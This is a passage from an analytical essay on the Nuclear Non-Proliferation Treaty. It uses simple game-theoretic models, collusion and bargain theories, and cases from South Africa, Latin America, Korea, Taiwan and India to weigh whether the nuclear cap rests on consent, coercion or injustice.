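Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B abstains. Abstaining is worth 4*p* to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so A abstains only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A thinks B is 60% likely to abstain, abstaining is worth 2.4 and arming is worth 2.6, so A builds a bomb that it would rather not have. B reasons the same way about A and builds one too.

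Now suppose inspectors visit B, and they would discover a secret programme half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, A's estimate of the probability that B has no programme rises from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.75, and A abstains. If they find a programme early enough, A can arm too and end up with 2 instead of 0. Because of that chance of a warning, A needs a probability of only one-half, rather than two-thirds, to abstain, so at 0.6 it would abstain even before the first report.

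Nobody has threatened A or B. Each keeps its promise because it prefers to, as long as it believes the other will. But the inspectors have to be reasonably good. If they would catch a secret programme only one time in ten, then after a clean report A puts the probability that B is keeping its promise at only 0.625, and A still arms. Before the Gulf War, safeguards were probably closer to that level than to an adequate one at detecting hidden plants.

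The model also assumes that both governments prefer a bomb-free region to a monopoly, and Aiken's remark about temptation suggests that some do not. If arming alone scores 5 instead of 3, A does best by arming whatever B does. Inspection can still hold A back if B would respond to a discovery by arming, which leaves A with 2. Cheating then beats honest abstention only if the chance of discovery is below one-third. But this works only if B can build a bomb quickly, and most countries can't. They depend on a stronger state to punish an ambitious neighbour that cheats, so in their case the argument that the cap needs no coercion fails.

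### What newcomers have said

Governments have described the treaty's value in similar terms. At the 1995 conference on its future, more than a hundred delegations spoke in the first week about what their own countries gained from it. Potter, who was advising Kyrgyzstan's delegation, found them nearly unanimous. The benefits they named included slower regional arms races and more confidence that potential adversaries had peaceful intentions. Diplomats tend to praise treaties their governments have signed, though, and Potter found such speeches perfunctory at later conferences.

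Mexico had made an economic version of the case much earlier. In *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, García Robles (1968) argued that a Latin America without nuclear weapons would spare its governments the cost of an arms race. A government can save this money only if its neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons.

Some of Potter's evidence suggests that fear of neighbours explains less than the model implies. A 13-country study he took part in found little sign of "reactive proliferation", in which one country's bomb prompts another's, even if Iran were to leave the treaty. But most of these countries' neighbours had already accepted inspection, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what the 13 governments would have feared without it.

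Sceptics also say that the treaty merely selects countries that never wanted the bomb. As CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* describes the dispute, defenders reply that membership reduces uncertainty about other states' behaviour and intentions. The sceptics' objection weakens the claim that the treaty changed minds more than it weakens the mutual-assurance argument, because a government with no nuclear ambitions still needs some way to prove that to a nervous neighbour.

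### Whether anyone struck a grand bargain in 1968

The better-known explanation for why newcomers signed is the grand bargain, in which they gave up the bomb and the incumbents promised civil technology and eventual disarmament in return. Diplomats often call nonproliferation, peaceful use and disarmament the treaty's three equal pillars. Lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) call this reading convenient for diplomacy but misleading, because it hides a conflict between the aims of stopping a small power's bomb from setting off a great-power war, which was Aiken's concern, and ending the great powers' own arms race.

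Several historians doubt that the bargain explains much. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on Andreas Wenger, Roland Popp (eds.)*, reviewed a collection of new archival work on the regime's origins. Francis Gavin thought it unclear whether either superpower took its promises on civil technology and disarmament very seriously. Eliza Gheorghe singled out Dane Swango's finding that the civil article demanded little of the United States, which went on helping countries when that suited its wider interests. Popp, Wenger and Liviu Horovitz later edited a volume on the negotiations that presents the global bargain as an idealised picture formed afterwards. Its studies of individual countries identify many motives, including alliances, commercial competition, prestige and worry about neighbours.

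The drafting record gives the bargain more support. In September 1967 Jorge Castañeda, the head of Mexico's delegation in Geneva, presented amendments to the superpowers' draft. William Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the disarmament article, Article VI, to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico's wording was tougher than the final text. Dunlap (2018) finds that a more specific Mexican draft, on ending the testing, manufacture and storage of nuclear weapons, lay behind Article VI. In the article on civil nuclear energy, according to a State Department telegram, Mexico wanted countries able to help others to have a "duty to contribute". The final text says they shall "co-operate in contributing". In June 1968 the superpowers accepted some further Latin American changes, as García Robles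 reported home.

Hunt (2015), in *The Birth of an International Community*, regards the outcome of the negotiations as a real bargain made possible by Latin American leadership and superpower cooperation. Sharp (2026), in *Three key moments helped build the nuclear order. Time to revisit*, likewise holds that the negotiators of 1968 reached an understanding about how nonproliferation and disarmament were linked.

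Newcomers asked for both promises before they signed, and the incumbents wrote diluted versions into the treaty, so the bargain was not invented later. It is much more doubtful that newcomers signed because of it. Mexico pressed for more ambitious disarmament goals than almost anyone, yet it rejected proposals to make approval of the treaty depend on concrete steps towards disarmament, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*. Mexico evidently thought the treaty worth having even if the incumbents were slow to disarm.

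### The extension of 1995

Newcomers had one more chance to set terms. Article X let a majority of the parties choose in 1995 between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for a further fixed period or periods. If the treaty had needed periodic renewal, newcomers could have threatened to withhold their support each time. The United States and its allies lobbied governments around the world for indefinite extension.

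The conference agreed on a package of three decisions and a resolution. One decision strengthened the five-yearly reviews. Another set out principles and objectives, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. It also called on suppliers to require safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material before making new deals. The third decision made the treaty permanent. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, because Egypt and other Arab members objected to a permanent treaty that Israel had not joined.

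The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Canada had gathered more than a hundred sponsors for making the treaty permanent, which was already a majority. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, got the conference to adopt a text stating that such a majority existed and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. Governments that had wanted a shorter term could allow the text to be adopted without endorsing it.

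How freely the hundred governments signed is open to dispute. In an H-Diplo (2024) roundtable on a book by Rebecca Gibbons, the reviewer Miller argued that she played down American coercion, which he thought was especially visible in 1995. A government would have sponsored the same text whether it valued its neighbours' promises or feared Washington, so the size of the majority cannot settle the matter. The newcomers did give up most of their leverage in 1995. The test ban, which negotiators finished in 1996, has still not entered into force, and in 2026 the members could not agree on a modest document reaffirming the 1995 decisions, according to Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.

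### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa's white minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs with uranium from its own enrichment plant. F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after he became president in 1989, but he revealed the programme only in March 1993, nearly two years after the country joined the treaty. IAEA inspectors then examined the plant's records and found no sign that material was missing.

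No foreign power bombed the plant or occupied the country. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was receding, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. In the model's terms, South Africa's estimate of its neighbours had improved. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which sanctions over apartheid had deepened, and many observers suspect that his government did not want a Black majority government to inherit the weapons.

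Argentina and Brazil come closest to the two-country table. They were regional rivals with secret enrichment work, and both refused for decades to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, a change that Scheinman connects with the end of their presumed weapons programmes. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney toured each other's sensitive nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, under which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear material and Argentine inspectors check Brazil's. The IAEA signed an agreement with them the same year and inspects alongside ABACC. Gavin and colleagues cite Tatiana Coutto's study, which attributes the restraint to the trust that these bilateral arrangements built.

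The Carter administration had pressed West Germany, without success, to cancel a large nuclear sale to Brazil. But Argentina and Brazil designed the inspections themselves, and Argentina joined the treaty only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their case is good evidence that neighbours can reassure each other without an incumbent in charge, which makes it weaker evidence that newcomers needed this treaty for that reassurance.

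### Consent between unequals

A critic can accept all this and still call the consent weak. Newcomers could only choose between a treaty that left five countries with nuclear weapons and no treaty, with the same five still armed. Even France, one of the five, complained in a note reproduced in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. The treaty's verification is also lopsided, and Gustavsson, in *Nuclear future*, wants independent observers to check disarmament too. The earliest signatories may have given up little. A statistical study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, which Potter discusses, found that countries joined quickly if they had safe surroundings or would have struggled to build a bomb, while those giving up more tended to delay.

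Part of the mutual-assurance argument holds despite this objection. Argentina gains from Brazil's abstention whether or not the distribution of weapons elsewhere is fair, and a poor set of options can still contain one worth taking. Governments could also refuse the bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel did, and no incumbent conquered them for it.

The argument is weakest when a newcomer fears an incumbent. Inspectors can reassure Finland about Sweden, but they can't reassure either country about Russia, which has threatened both with nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, according to Gustavsson. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and Russia later invaded it. Countries in that position either get protection from an alliance or go without, because the treaty offers no equivalent.

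Countries also consented because they believed they would fare better inside the treaty than outside it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear sales to countries without full safeguards, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Representatives of several countries that had joined fairly recently told Potter privately that their governments would have hesitated to join had they foreseen the exemption.

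## The view that the incumbents colluded to impose the cap

India's exemption is easier to understand if the incumbents ran the regime for their own benefit and bent its rules when that suited them. Some writers go further and treat the NPT as a cartel, with the United States and the Soviet Union protecting their monopoly by shutting everyone else out. This explains why the superpowers pressed governments to sign, but it fits Ireland and Mexico poorly. Ireland asked for such a treaty while Washington still opposed the idea.

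Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the cartel and grand bargain explanations. In their game-theoretic model, most governments prefer a world with few nuclear powers and comply willingly, while a few want the bomb whatever the wider consequences. Widespread restraint is possible only if the superpowers coerce those few governments, which is feasible only because there are so few. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

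The coercion also influences countries that don't have to be coerced. Hal Brands, one of four reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, notes that a government is more willing to forgo nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to keep its rivals from getting them.

### What it costs to hold newcomers back

A related model in Verdier (2008), *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer that pays pairs of local rivals not to arm. If both rivals abstain, each scores 0. If only one arms, it scores *z* − *c*, where *z* is the intensity of the rivalry and *c* is the cost of a bomb, and its unarmed rival scores −*z*. If both arm, each scores −*c*. As long as *z* is larger than *c*, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Neighbours A and B in the earlier example were easier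 to satisfy, since they would abstain if they trusted each other.

The nuclear powers offer a reward worth *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction worth *d* for staying out. A country whose rival abstains will join if *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*. If its rival arms, it will join if *a* − *z* is at least −*c* − *d*. Both conditions reduce to the same one:

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The reward and the threat together must at least match what the country would gain by arming.

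Suppose, using invented figures, that a bomb costs 2 and that the treaty's own benefits, such as easier access to civil nuclear technology, are worth 1 to any member. A country in a mild rivalry (*z* = 3) would gain 1 by arming, so the treaty alone is enough to dissuade it. A country with *z* = 5 would gain 3 and needs another 2 in protection or threats. A country with *z* = 12 would gain 10 and needs another 9. Verdier sorts real countries similarly. Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms, South Korea also needed a private deal, and the nuclear powers left a few countries outside and punished them for it.

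Verdier's nuclear powers deal with each country separately, whereas Coe and Vaynman's claim is about the total cost of holding the newcomers back. Suppose that a functioning cap is worth 25 to each superpower and that each unit of extra protection or threat costs them 1. (Verdier also makes threats costly, because a government must build a reputation for carrying them out.) Among 100 newcomers, let 10 have *z* = 5 and the rest *z* = 3. The superpowers can hold all of them back at a cost of 2 for each of the ten reluctant countries, which comes to 20 in total, or 10 per superpower. If 40 newcomers were reluctant, the total would be 80, but the cap is worth only 50 to the two superpowers together. They break even at 25 reluctant countries, so the cap is worth enforcing only if at least three-quarters of the newcomers comply willingly.

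The superpowers also cannot save money by ignoring the ten. If each of the ten armed itself and frightened three neighbours into wanting a bomb, 30 more countries would need an extra 2 each, at a total cost of 60.

Washington could afford to pay the 20 alone if Moscow did not interfere. But Moscow could answer each American threat with aid worth 2 to the threatened country. Washington would then have to spend 4 per country, or 40 in total, which is more than the cap is worth to it, and Moscow would gain some client states. Coe and Vaynman therefore identify two reasons for the superpowers to collude: to share the cost of enforcement and to avoid being exploited by each other.

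Russia and China now help Iran in ways that break the arrangement. Both once backed sanctions and negotiations aimed at its nuclear programme. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), both now resist such pressure, and China buys more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of three historical cases by the American research organisation CNA, finds that cooperation between nuclear rivals is more likely to last when policymakers take a long view, do not worry about who gains more, and could not easily hide cheating. Few of those conditions hold between Washington, Moscow and Beijing today.

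Joining the treaty is also not the same as complying with it. Let *h* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, and *s* the penalty for being caught. On Verdier's assumptions, a cheat that escapes notice keeps both the reward and the bomb, while one that inspectors catch loses the reward and pays the penalty. A member therefore complies only if

*h*(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose the country with *z* = 5 receives rewards worth the full 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 3 is enough to deter it. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be 27. Before the IAEA learned to look for undeclared plants, the incumbents would have needed threats so severe that newcomers might reasonably have doubted them.

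### West Germany and the change of policy

The superpowers did not collude from the start. Coe and Vaynman argue that they could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but that until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting some of its client states have nuclear weapons. After the crises that shook NATO in 1956 and 1957, the Eisenhower administration began to share some nuclear arms and knowledge with its European allies. In 1960 a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that American control over some of the weapons there had become dangerously weak.

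West Germany gave the two superpowers a common interest. According to Watkins in *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, it had renounced a national weapons programme in 1954 but kept open the possibility of a share in a European bomb and hoped for French help. Moscow feared a German bomb after its losses in the Second World War, and Washington disliked France's ambitions. Watkins traces the General Assembly's 1961 resolution to this common interest, a less idealistic origin than Frank Aiken's campaign. The common interest better explains why both superpowers accepted the resolution than why anyone proposed it.

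The superpowers then argued for years over NATO's plans to share nuclear weapons. The best known was the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) treats the conflict between these plans and a nonproliferation agreement as central to the negotiations, in which each superpower also contended with its own allies. Washington eventually let the proposal lapse. Moscow accepted wording in Article I that allowed American warheads to stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Bonn kept American protection and gained a seat in the NATO group that discussed nuclear planning, but gave up the prospect of its own bomb.

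A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, according to a document found by the historian Balázs Szalontai. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

Restraining West Germany also made it easier to restrain other countries. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no wish to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Verdier counts Sweden among the countries that the treaty alone satisfied, while Bell et al. (2023) list it with West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as a country that American policy coerced or persuaded out of a weapons programme. Erlander's remark suggests that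 Sweden needed little coercion once others had restrained West Germany.

Scholars disagree about what changed the superpowers' minds. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the trouble that newly armed allies caused, France inside NATO and China in its quarrel with Moscow. Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing their work in Maddux and Macdonald, thinks these quarrels had some influence but were not decisive. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, and that the larger change was that Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. While the United States was out of range, it could strengthen NATO by sharing nuclear weapons. Once it was vulnerable, any additional country able to launch them might drag it into a war that destroyed it, and the Berlin and Cuban crises made both superpowers feel this danger. If Nuti is right, the incumbents' collusion depended on their ability to destroy each other, and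 unruly allies alone would not have produced it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s the United States used two Asian governments' dependence on its protection to stop them from building nuclear weapons. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began secret work on a bomb after the United States withdrew an army division from his country in 1971. His government also arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

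According to Verdier, Washington threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American-designed reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops in the country. Seoul gave up the French plant. In Verdier's notation, the threat to the reactor was *d* and the troops were *a*. The United States did not need to send soldiers, because its troops were already there by invitation and it could threaten to withdraw them.

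The offer was less attractive when American protection looked uncertain. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 presidential campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. The alliance treaty would have remained, but senior officials in Seoul again considered a weapons programme, and the American ambassador complained to Washington that they did not understand its costs or risks. Carter later abandoned the withdrawal, and South Korea did not build a bomb. Brands asks how much of such restraint came from the American guarantee itself and how much from the troops who made it believable. The reaction to Carter's plan suggests that the troops mattered a good deal.

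Verdier describes a similar course of events in Taiwan in 1975–76. In September 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that the island would not acquire reprocessing facilities, but nuclear work continued. This may be partly because the United States had less protection to offer Taiwan than South Korea, since it was moving towards recognising Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. After a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the United States in 1988, Washington had Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

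Neither South Korea nor Taiwan lost its territory or independence, so both are good examples of a cap without conquest. They are less useful as a guide to how an incumbent might restrain an enemy. Both depended on the United States for fuel and much of their security, so the United States could hurt them by withdrawing help, but it had far less help to withdraw from North Korea.

Soviet protection may have worked the same way. Verdier links faster nuclear work in North Korea, Iraq and Iran to the collapse of Soviet security guarantees in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The explanation fits North Korea best. Iraq's secret programme was already large before the guarantees disappeared.

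### Inhibition as an American aim

Francis Gavin sees cases like these as part of a consistent American policy, which he calls the "strategies of inhibition". The United States sought to prevent other states, friends as well as enemies, from acquiring independent nuclear forces, and to reverse or limit the consequences when prevention failed. Gavin ranks inhibition beside the two aims that historians usually ascribe to American policy after 1945, containing communism and spreading open markets. He groups its methods into legal measures, coercion and assurance, which Washington used in different combinations. He argues that the United States acted out of self-interest and that any gain in world safety was a welcome by-product.

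Officials sometimes described their goals in these terms. In 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said that American policy should be to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries. A 1992 planning document, quoted in *American Affairs*, warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons against regional enemies and lead them towards global competition with the United States. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so containing it cannot have been the reason for this concern.

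Inhibition can cover almost any policy. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, observes that Gavin and like-minded scholars count civil nuclear aid, warheads stationed in allied countries and even the Multilateral Force as methods of preventing proliferation. If sharing weapons and refusing to share them both count, it is hard to say what evidence would show that Washington had neglected this aim. Macdonald thinks that archival work on particular cases has dealt with this problem so far, but that doing so gets harder as the list of methods grows.

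Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, adds that governments have had reasons to exaggerate their consistency. While promoting the treaty, the Johnson administration claimed in background papers that every American government since the Second World War had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It left out "Atoms for Peace", which many historians think helped the technology to spread. Roehrlich also asks how earlier superpower cooperation, on the IAEA's creation and on the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, fits into a theory in which the collusion dates to the later 1960s.

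### When suppliers compete

The incumbents also had to restrain the companies and governments that sold nuclear technology. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* attributes the fact that there are nine nuclear powers, rather than the twenty-five or more that some analysts predicted, to the state of this market. Without a cartel of suppliers, each new seller increases competition. A seller that insists on strict safeguards risks losing the order to one that does not, and buyers can play sellers off against each other. The resulting sales leave some countries with a bomb and others with the capacity to build one. The great powers try to limit transfers and attach safeguards, and their success depends partly on how power is distributed among them.

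Supplier competition also changes the earlier arithmetic. If it cut the cost of a bomb from 2 to 1, each of the 90 countries with *z* = 3 would gain 2 by arming, so the treaty's benefits, worth 1, would no longer satisfy it. The superpowers would have to provide another 1 to each of these countries and 3 to each of the ten in sharper rivalries. Their total cost would rise from 20 to 120, well beyond what the cap is worth to them. Cheaper technology can therefore make willing members reluctant even if no country's fear of its neighbours has changed.

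Verdier argues that before 1977 the superpowers used their effective monopoly on reactor fuel to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, even if the customer was outside the treaty. Other exporters then weakened the superpowers' position. The Americans stopped France's sale to South Korea by putting pressure on the buyer, which relied on them for its defence. They failed to stop West Germany's sale of nuclear plants to Brazil by putting pressure on the seller, although it also relied on them for its defence. One plausible reason is that West Germany risked an important export contract and some American goodwill, while South Korea risked its security.

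### Exceptions for useful friends

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all had friendly relations with the United States and built nuclear weapons anyway. The usual explanation is that Washington sacrificed nonproliferation to strategy or domestic politics. Using declassified documents and interviews, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux and Macdonald also review, argue that Washington instead adopted a second-best policy. It tried to stop each programme, failed, and then sought an understanding that the country would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. The model was a 1969 understanding between President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. On this reasoning, an open test could have damaged the new treaty and prompted other countries to build bombs.

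The policy had some effect. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence found apparent preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert and told the Americans, who confirmed the finding with satellite photographs. The United States and other Western governments then pressed South Africa, which abandoned the site. Few episodes fit Coe and Vaynman's theory better, since the superpowers shared intelligence against a government that the United States regarded as a partner. Brands credits American pressure with helping to keep South Africa's capability out of public view until its government gave up the weapons.

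Pakistan is harder to fit. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the Americans still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration then gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid. In 1990, with Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, Washington cut off most of that aid over the bomb. The timing suggests that Washington gave nonproliferation more weight once it needed Pakistan less.

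Nuti finds Rabinowitz's earlier book on these deals more persuasive than the joint article. The book shows presidents bargaining and changing course, with Carter more committed to the treaty than Nixon or Reagan, whereas the article makes American policy look too continuous. He judges that "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped the non-proliferation one" when the two conflicted. Macdonald similarly suspects that if Israel had been less valuable, Washington would have done more, perhaps by linking its sale of F-4 fighters to Israel's signature on the treaty.

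Soviet policy towards India followed the same pattern. The Soviet government resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 because it feared that West Germany would use the same arguments. It did not criticise India's test of a device in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and an armed India could help to balance China. Each superpower was more relaxed about a bomb that a friend might hold than about one that threatened its own interests.

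Uneven punishment may also have a less cynical explanation. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcing states use a violator's policy preferences to judge whether punishment is likely to work and how much harm the violation will do if it goes unpunished. They can infer those preferences partly from which other nonproliferation agreements the country has joined. This could explain leniency towards a country with a good record in the regime, but it does little to explain leniency towards Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the treaty.

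These exceptions weaken Gavin's claim that inhibition was as important as containment. They weaken the collusion theory less, because it only requires the superpowers to stop most of the reluctant newcomers. By 1990 the tolerated exceptions were Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa. In the worked example, the cap fails only if such countries frighten enough of their neighbours into arming, and the incumbents had a way to reduce that fear.

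### Violations that Washington kept quiet

An incumbent that discovers a secret weapons programme usually gains by exposing it. Publicity brings other governments into the effort to stop the programme and reassures them that someone is monitoring compliance. But if the incumbent cannot stop the programme, publicity may only convince the violator's neighbours that they need a bomb too. It can also show other members that the rules are weaker than they supposed and that breaking them does less harm to their reputation. An incumbent therefore has reason to hide a violation that it cannot reverse and expects others to copy. Declassified American documents show that officials roughly followed this rule, sharing intelligence when they thought pressure could work and concealing it when they judged a programme irreversible.

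The calculation resembles the one facing neighbour A, which arms once it puts the probability that B is abstaining below two-thirds. If rumours leave A 70% sure that B has no bomb, A still abstains. Proof that B has one lowers that probability to zero, and A builds its own. By keeping the proof secret, the incumbent limits the increase to one new nuclear power instead of two.

Governments eventually realise that incumbents hide some violations, so they are less reassured when Washington reports none. Those that joined the treaty to learn what their neighbours were doing are also relying on an incumbent that sometimes prefers them not to know.

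Egypt had more at stake than most states. Verdier cites the view that it would have pursued a bomb without American diplomacy. As part of that diplomacy, the United States passed on an assurance that Israel "will not introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, a phrase that left open whether Israel already had them. The assurance did not deceive the Egyptian government for long. Israel's silence may still have helped to keep Egypt from arming, because an Egyptian president could tolerate an unannounced arsenal more easily than one that Israel had tested in public.

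## The view that the cap is an unjust two-tier order

Egypt learned to live with a neighbour's unannounced arsenal, but India rejected the rule that decided which countries could have one. People who call the cap unjust usually make one or more of three complaints: that the treaty gives five countries a right it denies to everyone else, that the five promised to disarm and have not, and that the incumbents treat newcomers with contempt, as too poor or excitable to own the bomb. These complaints are separate, since a government can break its word to countries it respects or fully comply with an unequal treaty. Steady cuts would answer the charge of a broken promise long before they made rights equal, and the incumbents could stop treating newcomers with contempt without giving up any warheads.

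### India's refusal

India, Argentina and Brazil abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the voting record the IAEA printed that year. India never signed the treaty, and in May 1998, 24 years after its first nuclear test, it carried out five more.

*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's 1998 tests, defends them on the premise that every country's security interests are equally legitimate. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, argues that this premise allows only two policies. Either nobody has nuclear weapons, or any country that needs them may have them. India had spent decades proposing the first, calling for a test ban in 1954, a non-discriminatory nonproliferation treaty in 1965 and a phased plan for abolition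 in 1988. The nuclear powers rejected most of these ideas. China, which had attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian prime ministers sought an outside security guarantee without success. In Singh's account, India took the second course because the permanent extension of the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1995 had legitimised the five arsenals for good and China was helping Pakistan with its bomb. If deterrence works for Western countries, he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

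Singh counts as privileged under "nuclear apartheid" not only the treaty's five nuclear powers but also NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, because American weapons protect these allies. He says that only Africa and southern Asia lie outside such arrangements. This oversimplifies, since much of the Middle East and Southeast Asia had no nuclear protector either. But he is right that a country gives up much less by forgoing the bomb if an ally will use one on its behalf.

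Some South Asians rejected Singh's defence. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that India was safer in early 1998 than a decade earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that the tests betrayed India's own doctrine that nuclear deterrence is "abhorrent". Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, took the dispute over principle more seriously. His *Engaging India* (Brookings, 2016) traces the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules.

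Singh's argument for India's arsenal also covers Pakistan, which he accepts is now a nuclear weapons state, and would cover Iran. One of his headings is "Join the Club", but India's joining added an arsenal to the world without changing the position of the remaining non-nuclear countries.

### Who can be trusted with the bomb

In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among American weapons scientists, calls the way the incumbents justify the inequality "nuclear orientalism". The term adapts Edward Said's name for the Western habit of picturing the East as the West's opposite, impulsive where the West is rational. Gusterson examines four common arguments against letting poorer countries have the bomb: they can't afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, their weapons would be unsafe, and their governments are immature.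 He replies that the same arguments count against the incumbents.

On cost, Gusterson notes that the United States spent 4% of its national product on its armed forces around the time of the Indian tests, against India's 2.8%, while millions of Americans lived in poverty. On stability, analysts often say that Indian and Pakistani missiles would arrive within minutes, whereas the superpowers had half an hour's warning. Gusterson answers that the superpowers had that much warning only of missiles fired from each other's home territory, and that submarines off the coast could strike much sooner. Both superpowers also put several accurate warheads on one missile, so a single missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and each side had reason to fire early rather than lose its force. On safety, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland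 in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium.

In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson finds the same assumption in Potter, whose review of the treaty's record is otherwise friendly to newcomers. Potter had written that public opinion might restrain democracies such as Japan and Sweden from building a bomb but would probably matter little in many developing countries. Gusterson points out that the United States, Britain and France all decided to build the bomb without any public debate.

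His quotations show that many American officials and experts talked this way, but not that the cap depends on such talk. Aiken's case for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons rested on fear and temptation, which he ascribed to governments in general, and the country that most worried the superpowers in the 1960s was West Germany.

People can also oppose new arsenals without thinking badly of the countries that would own them. If every arsenal, whoever owned it, had an independent 1% chance each year of a disastrous accident or misjudgement, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 9% with nine arsenals and about 22% with twenty-five. The 1% is an invented figure, but it shows why someone who thinks a twenty-fifth nuclear power would be as careful as the United States still has good reason to oppose it. The same risk is a reason to oppose the nine existing arsenals, and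 Gusterson does. He says any country can end up with an irrational leader, so only abolition would make the world safe from nuclear war.

Contempt may also work against the cap. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes India's 1998 nuclear tests partly to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". If a country wants the bomb partly to be taken seriously, telling it that it is too immature to have one is a poor way to dissuade it.

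### The disarmament promise

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court held that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this central point, and the president's casting vote decided it.

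The court based that reservation partly on the right of every state to survive, which India has as much as Russia does. It also took account of the long-standing policy of deterrence. The Chinese judge, Shi Jiuyong, objected that the practice of a few powerful states and their allies should not carry such weight in a legal system built on sovereign equality.

The judges unanimously found a duty to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They read Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, as requiring disarmament itself as well as an effort to achieve it. This is the strongest legal support for the charge of a broken promise. But advisory opinions do not bind governments, and no country can conclude a treaty alone, so each nuclear power can blame the others for the lack of one. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67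 nuclear tests, tried in 2014 to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six did not accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three by narrow votes, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

### Warheads then and now

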